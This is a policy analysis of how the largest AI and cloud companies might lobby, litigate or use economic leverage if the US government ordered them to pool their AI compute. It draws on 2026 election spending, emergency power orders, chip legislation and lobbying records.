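AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Most of the $79 million did not come from the four companies.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. The four companies are connected to this fight only indirectly, through Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

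Meta instead spent its own money on state politics. By February 2026 it had put $65 million into two super PACs that support industry-friendly state candidates, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). That amount is equal to most of what all the AI super PACs together spent on Congress. Meta and Google also funded another super PAC for California legislative races. With preemption stuck in Congress, the two companies had good reason to try to influence the legislatures writing the state laws. Microsoft and Amazon are not known to have made election contributions on a comparable scale.

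The spending on state elections seems to have been effective. Technology companies and investors put at least $50 million into California's legislative races, and ten Democrats they backed won, according to Wolffe's *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (2026). CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) found that technology interests had supplied at least a fifth of all contributions to outside groups in those races. Most of the wins came in safe Democratic districts, where the money could help one Democrat beat another. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) describes how the spending became an issue in some races.

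The AI networks did worse in congressional races. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election was for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent $4.8 million on her by Stan's count, or about $4.1 million according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning.

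These results are weaker evidence that AI money is ineffective than they seem. Much of the money on the losing side came from the cryptocurrency industry, including $64 million in a single Senate race in Ohio. Democrats also did well across the country, so a super PAC that had backed Republicans in close races for any reason would have lost most of them. And in late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

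The networks had spent far more in the primaries, especially on the Manhattan congressional race of Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to another candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have punished an author of a state AI law, but it did not get a friendlier member of Congress.

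### Can an unpopular industry still win?

Public opinion is against the companies. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Opinion on data centers was less settled in March, when a Pew survey found that about a third of Americans thought they did more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life. By September, Pew reported that views had become more negative. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, though places that put a data center on the ballot probably had more opposition to begin with.

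Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The group wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has an interest in making it look successful. But campaigns usually test advertisements before paying to broadcast them, and it is unlikely that so many campaigns misread their voters.

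Unpopular industries still win often, because most people who dislike an industry do not vote on that basis. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, for example, spent heavily in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. The next year, Congress passed the industry's preferred law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, with votes from both parties. Fairshake only had to convince lawmakers that opposing cryptocurrency was risky, not convince the public that it was good.

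That threat weakens when the industry's spending fails to win races. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026 despite the industry's $64 million. Fairshake's spokesman pointed out that the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Backing safe candidates earns goodwill and raises the group's win rate, but it does not make politicians afraid to oppose the industry. In October, even OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

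The industry has had more success in keeping laws from passing. Members of the outgoing Congress introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Congress passed no broad AI regulation before the election, despite the polls. Lobbying explains only part of this, since Congress struggles to pass laws on most subjects, but companies that want to avoid regulation benefit from the deadlock regardless of its cause. Preemption was a poor goal for them partly because it required Congress to act.

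### Reporting clusters and checking cloud customers

The companies have reacted more mildly to rules about compute itself. The 2023 Biden order on training runs also required any company with a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the government. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second in one data center, or around 100,000 Nvidia H100s at the 16-bit precision often used for training. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports quarterly, but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

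None of the four companies sued over the reporting duty, even though the government based it on the Defense Production Act. Reporting took little effort, and a lawsuit could have made a company look as if it had something to hide. But the reports would have given officials a list of the clusters worth pooling. If a later administration brought the duty back, the companies would have reason to object more strongly, because they could no longer assume that officials only wanted information.

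In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers. The department did not publish a full proposal until January 2024. By then it also wanted cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. Industry groups objected to the cost and warned that customers might move to foreign providers. The rule was still unfinished when Biden left office in January 2025.

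The burden would have fallen on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, since Meta has no cloud business. How much their objections contributed to the delay is unclear, because the department also had other work and answered to two administrations. But slow rulemaking helps lobbyists, because it gives companies several chances to comment and ask for exemptions, and time to wait for an election. Anthropic had no such chances in June 2026, when the Commerce Department gave it a few hours to cut off its foreign users.

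### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 some of the companies supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have allocated chips in their favor. It required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill that October.

The bill resembled a priority order, except that it would have given priority to private companies instead of the government. Nvidia, which would have lost some freedom to choose its customers, said that it already served American buyers first and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist.

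The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had backed the bill publicly and that officials in Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they supported it. The evidence for Amazon's support is weaker because it rests on accounts of private conversations. Google and Meta had not taken a position. Google had less to gain than the others because it designs most of its own AI chips. Meta's silence is harder to explain because it buys many chips from Nvidia and would have benefited, though it may not have wanted to annoy its main supplier.

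Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority in buying chips, so it would be awkward for either to argue in court or in Congress that the government should never decide who gets scarce chips. Their support does not commit them to accepting a compute pooling mandate, which would take the use of chips they had already bought. But in opposing one, both would do better to argue about price, or about whether a particular order was necessary.

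Congress dropped the act from the final defense bill in December 2025, although the Senate had already passed it. Amazon and Microsoft supported the act, and Nvidia opposed it. Nvidia had fewer lobbyists and spent $1.4 million on lobbying that quarter, a fifth of what Amazon and Microsoft spent together. But it had better access to the White House. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a good relationship with the president and met him that same week, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, also opposed the act.

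### Lobbying against a pooling order

If a president needed a new law to pool compute, the companies would be in a strong position because they would only have to keep the bill below 60 votes in the Senate, and they have offices, data centers or customers in almost every state. A real emergency would weaken this advantage by making the bill the most visible issue in the country. Senators who abandoned the moratorium to avoid looking careless about children would also be reluctant to seem unconcerned about a Chinese superintelligence.

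A president who relied on existing law would not need Congress to approve his order. If the companies persuaded Congress to pass a bill stopping him, he could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Even with the president's support, the companies have not won a simple majority in the Senate for preempting state AI laws, so lobbying Congress would probably not stop an order in time.

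The companies could get more from Congress by lobbying over the funding. If the government meant to pay market rent, it would need a very large appropriation, and the companies could ask Congress to attach conditions, such as an end date or a ban on using the chips to build products that compete with the companies' own. Blocking the funding altogether would be risky, though, because the president might then take the chips and pay less.

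The companies' best opportunity to lobby would come before anyone was discussing an order. The renewal of the Defense Production Act, for example, is a technical bill, and a short clause that excluded computing services or limited how long an allocation order can last might pass with little attention. A company that asked for such a clause would risk drawing attention to a power that officials had not planned to use. It could reduce that risk by asking through a trade association, as part of a longer list of requests.

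The companies' unpopularity might matter less in a dispute over pooling than it did in the elections. People who think AI is moving too fast have little reason to support a national project designed to speed it up. Many Democrats would also hesitate to give President Trump control of the country's AI compute, even if they dislike the companies that own it. The companies might therefore find allies among their critics, in a coalition as varied as the one that opposed the moratorium, which ranged from Republican governors to child safety groups. A mandate meant to slow AI down would be harder for them to fight, because those critics might support it.

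The companies would probably get better results if someone else made their case in public. Businesses and hospitals about to lose their cloud services would get more public sympathy than Amazon. Politicians already use AI industry money against the candidates who benefit from it. One advertisement in North Carolina attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican House candidate, for her support from an AI super PAC, and she lost.

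The lab receiving the chips would also lobby, in favor of the order. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier, according to POGO. The labs have smaller budgets than the hyperscalers, but they would be asking for something the president already wanted.

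## The October 2026 power order and who depends on whom

Lobbying and litigation take time, so once a dispute had begun, each side would rely more on what it could withhold. The government needs the four companies to run its cloud services and keep building data centers, and the companies need electricity, imported chips and export licenses. Officials already have emergency powers over electricity, and in 2026 they directed them at data centers for the first time.

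### An order that nobody used

On October 12, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued an emergency order to PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states. PJM's region includes northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers. Many power plants were closed for autumn maintenance when unusually warm weather arrived.

The order let PJM direct backup generators to run as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 energy emergency alert, when utilities may cut off customers. It took effect on October 13 and expired on October 16, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026).

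The legal basis was section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a 1935 provision that lets the energy secretary require the generation or delivery of electricity in an emergency. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), a July order to PJM with a very similar backup clause, required owners to run their generators if directed and named hyperscalers' data centers among the sites it covered. It exempted hospitals, defense sites and other critical facilities, and it allowed owners to seek repayment. PJM had asked for authority over sites that draw at least 50 megawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). Fifty megawatts is enough to run roughly 35,000 H100s.

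Federal orders like the one in October are new but no longer rare. Souder (2026), in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, writes that it was the ninth PJM had received that year and that PJM had used none of them, including October's. PJM came close on July 2, when demand in the region reached a record. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists at least eight similar orders for Texas, the Carolinas and the Southwest Power Pool.

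On October 13 and 14, PJM instead called on customers that had agreed to cut their electricity use when the grid is short, in return for advance payment. This met its needs without using its authority to compel.

No public response to the October order from Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta has surfaced. After a similar order in May, the law firm Gibson Dunn told data center companies to expect more. Its *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026) suggests they consider more carefully where they build and what their contracts say about interruptions, but does not mention suing. The clearest objections came from environmentalists, who worried in January about diesel exhaust near homes (Inside Climate News, *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*).

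The companies' silence is weak evidence of how they would respond to a compute pooling mandate. The October order lasted four days and cost them nothing. Even if PJM had used it, the chips could have kept doing the same work for the same customers.

### Could officials use electricity as a threat?

Section 202(c) does not let officials control what a data center computes, but an administration might try to use it to restrict a company's electricity during a dispute over chips. The administration would need a real shortage to justify the order. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), the court limited the authority to grid risks that need an immediate response from the Department of Energy. Judges would probably reject an order meant to pressure Amazon in a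 dispute.

Cutting the power would also idle the chips that the national project wanted. It would make more sense as a way to stop an owner's training runs. Backup generators would keep a data center running, but Virginia limits the dirtier ones to 500 hours of emergency use, or about three weeks. A site with its own power plant could run much longer.

The grid depends on data centers too. On July 22, data centers in northern Virginia disconnected and 3.8 gigawatts of demand dropped off the grid, the largest such event in PJM's history (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). The lost demand was equal to about a third of all data center demand on PJM's system. Nothing suggests that anyone did it on purpose, and a company that did would face prosecution. But PJM needs the data center owners' engineers to help prevent a repeat.

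PJM also relies on others to pass on its instructions. It would contact transmission line owners, who would work with local utilities, who would call the data centers. Under PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), PJM moves to the next stage of the emergency once it hears that utilities have tried to reach the data centers, whether or not the generators have started. An order to run another lab's training job for months would depend far more on the data center owner's cooperation.

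### What the government cannot supply itself

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and civilian agencies use the same companies for email, storage and many other services. Replacing them would be slow. Choosing suppliers alone took just over three years, from the JEDI award to the contracts that replaced it. The Pentagon allowed six months to remove one family of AI models, Anthropic's Claude.

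The federal government kept using Microsoft's services even after a federal review board blamed a serious breach on a series of avoidable mistakes by the company. In that 2023 breach, Chinese hackers read the Microsoft-hosted email of senior officials at the State and Commerce departments.

The government is also short of its own AI compute. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote to congressional leaders on May 26 that Washington had underinvested in it. He asked for a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical operators, which he called "strategic compute" and compared to the country's oil reserve. He cited the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran one of OpenAI's models, as an exception.

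OpenAI would gain from such a reserve because the government would want models to run on it. But Lehane cites a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI, which suggests officials agreed there was a shortage. At the 2025 price of about $15,000 a year per H100-equivalent, $9 billion would rent 600,000 of them for a year, about a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Renting half of the four companies' compute would cost more than ten times as much.

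If the government owned the chips, it would still need people to replace failed parts, keep the network stable and restart crashed training runs. Nvidia's chips are common enough that the government could hire these people from other cloud companies or from Nvidia. Far fewer people outside Google and Amazon know how to run TPUs or Trainium at large scale, and the two companies maintain most of the software that makes the chips useful.

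A national project would also need the companies to keep investing. They plan to spend more than $700 billion this year, mostly on data centers and their equipment. Congress could in theory appropriate that much, but that is close to the annual defense budget before the recent increases.

### Using cloud services and staff as leverage

A cloud company could threaten to stop serving the government. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. But none of the four companies is known to have cut off a US agency to win a dispute with Washington.

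The threat would be weak against the US government, because a priority order clearly covers cloud services that a company already sells. Officials could order Microsoft to keep the Pentagon's systems running, and could prosecute executives who willfully refused. The threat would also alarm Microsoft's other customers, especially foreign governments that already worry about depending on an American company. Declining to bid for new federal work would be safer, but it would take years to have much effect.

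Slow cooperation is more plausible because Google has already shown how many disputes a company can raise while carrying out a court order. A company could answer every question from the receiving lab but have its lawyers check each reply first. It could supply the existing version of its chip software and leave the lab to fix the bugs. This would do the company little harm at first, but messages showing that the delays were deliberate could lead to prosecution if officials found them.

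Employees have opposed government work on their own initiative. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract. Management has since become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

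A chief executive could not order employees to resign in protest, but might do little to keep them. Losing them would hurt the company too, because it would need the same people to run the half of its compute it had kept. Resignations also cannot be reversed when the dispute ends. The company would do better to warn officials about departures than to encourage them.

### Canceled construction and a market fall

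The companies could slow their spending without disobeying anybody. A simple example shows how little it might take. Suppose a chip and its share of the building cost $50,000, and the chip earns $15,000 a year for four years, or $60,000 in total. If there is a chance *s* that the government takes the chip immediately and pays half the market rent, the expected income is

60,000 − 30,000*s*

This falls below the cost once *s* is more than one in three. The $50,000 is invented, and a real company would also count interest, electricity and staff, so it might stop building at a lower risk. Its finance department would reject the next data center, and the company would not need to coordinate with its competitors or announce a protest.

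There is no documented case of a hyperscaler canceling construction to punish the US government. But changes in expected construction already affect public planning. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts who think PJM's planned purchase of new power supplies could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 because utilities had lowered their forecasts for data centers and other large customers.

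Some voters would welcome cancellations. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that without data centers, one auction for future power supplies would have cost about $6.5 billion less than its actual $16.4 billion. Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*, notes that $6.2 billion of that difference came from data centers that were not yet operating. A construction freeze would most hurt builders, chipmakers and towns expecting tax revenue. A company that stopped work would still owe for equipment it had agreed to buy, and its rivals could take any chips and grid connections it gave up.

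A market fall could pressure the president faster. In April 2025, stocks and government bonds dropped after he announced tariffs on most of the world, and a week later he paused many of the tariffs for 90 days. Investors might react just as badly to an order that took the chips of four of the country's most valuable companies for a token payment.

The companies could not control such a fall, and it would hurt their employees and executives, who are partly paid in stock. Amazon and Alphabet, whose capital spending exceeds the cash they generate, would also find it harder to borrow. A president who believed China was about to build superintelligence might accept the losses, though they would be harder to justify for a trade policy.

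### What the companies need from Washington

Grid connections are probably the companies' most urgent need, but the federal government controls only part of the process. Federal regulators oversee transmission and wholesale markets, while states regulate most retail rates and local lines. In July 2026 New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. The president could not lift it as a reward for cooperation, though he could support a lawsuit or press Congress to override it.

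The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) matters more. In June it opened proceedings with the regional grid operators it regulates about large loads such as data centers, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that PJM, one of those operators, has proposed that during shortages it would first cut power to new data centers of 50 megawatts or more, unless they bring their own supply. Rules like these could delay or speed up billions of dollars of construction. But they apply to every data center in a region, so they are a clumsy way to punish one company.

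In April 2026 President Trump made two determinations under the Defense Production Act that help the companies. One found that the strained grid was a growing threat to national defense, and the other that financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers were holding up large energy projects. Both use section 303, part of the title that covers purchases and financial support, and neither requires anything of data centers. An administration could steer the resulting money toward projects that serve cooperative companies. But having declared that the country urgently needs more power, it would struggle to justify delaying a power line to Amazon.

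In March, major technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to supply or buy their own power and pay for the infrastructure they need. *DCC Statement on White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, from an industry group called the Data Center Coalition, thanked the president but added that "data centers are not optional infrastructure." The coalition's *DCC Statement on Ratepayer Protection Pledge 2.0* (2026), which followed a second version of the pledge in July, was also friendly. So far, the industry has preferred to trade promises for political support. If the companies keep their promises by building power plants next to their data centers, they will also depend less on the grid, which officials could use against them.

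Tariffs would be a more direct threat. The Supreme Court took away one of the president's tariff powers in February, but another law lets him tax imports that threaten national security. He used it in January to put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips, exempting those meant for American data centers. If he withdrew that exemption and extended the tariff to all the chips and servers the companies import, they would owe about $90 billion a year, assuming half of their capital spending went on such equipment. That is nearly as much as the market rent on half of their compute. The tariff would also make the national project's future chips more expensive.

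The Commerce Department can act even faster through export controls. Microsoft, Amazon and Google need licenses to put advanced chips in some foreign data centers, and officials could delay them without giving a public reason. The Fable 5 directive showed that officials can also restrict an AI model within hours. Meta has no cloud customers abroad to lose, but officials could issue the same kind of directive against its models if they considered them dangerous.

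Losing federal contracts would do the companies limited financial harm. Amazon's cloud division now takes in as much every three weeks as JEDI, the Pentagon's cancelled cloud contract, would have paid at most over ten years. A supply chain risk designation would do more damage if it drove away private companies that sell to the military, but the government would have to find somewhere else to run its own systems.

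The federal government can also be slow to pay, even when the law entitles a company to its costs. The energy company TransAlta has been under emergency orders since 2025 to keep a coal-fired unit in Washington state available. In October 2026 FERC rejected TransAlta's proposal for recovering the costs for at least the second time, though the company may try again, according to Troutman Energy Report. If the government offered a hyperscaler market rent for its chips, the company would want the money in advance.

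### A dispute of one month or one year

Both sides could survive a month without an agreement. The difference is how much pressure each could apply in that time.

| Source of pressure | After one month | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution or export directives | Strong | Strong, unless a court intervenes |
| Tariffs and federal contracts | Moderate | Strong, but costly to the government |
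| Slow technical cooperation | Moderate, strongest for TPUs and Trainium | Weaker as the government trains its own staff |
| Staff departures | Weak | Moderate |
| Canceled construction | Weak | Strong |
| Market fall | Possibly strong | Uncertain |

In a one-month dispute, the government would probably outlast the companies. It could threaten executives personally within days, while data centers already under construction would keep opening whatever the companies decided about later ones. The companies could easily afford the month, but few executives would risk prison over the money at stake in it.

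The government would have a harder month if it needed Google's TPUs. A few weeks of poor support from Google could stop a lab unfamiliar with TPUs from getting useful work out of them, and officials could not wait that long in a real emergency. They would probably start with other chips, then return to Google with a better offer.

Over a year, the four companies would probably outlast the government if they stayed together. The chips the government had taken would be a shrinking share of the world's compute, and to replace them it would need the companies' money or an enormous appropriation. Congress, under Democratic control from January 2027, might refuse the appropriation. Microsoft could hold out longest because it has the least need to borrow.

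A single company would be much less likely to last a year. The other three would be glad to take its customers, its federal contracts and its place in the queue for chips, and their construction would replace any that it canceled.

The government could weaken the companies' best leverage by promising not to take any chips installed after the order. Each company would then have a reason to keep building, and the national project could rent the new chips at market prices. The promise would work only if the companies believed it, and a president who had just taken half their compute would have trouble persuading them. An act of Congress would be more convincing, as would a contract that required the government to pay a large penalty for breaking it.
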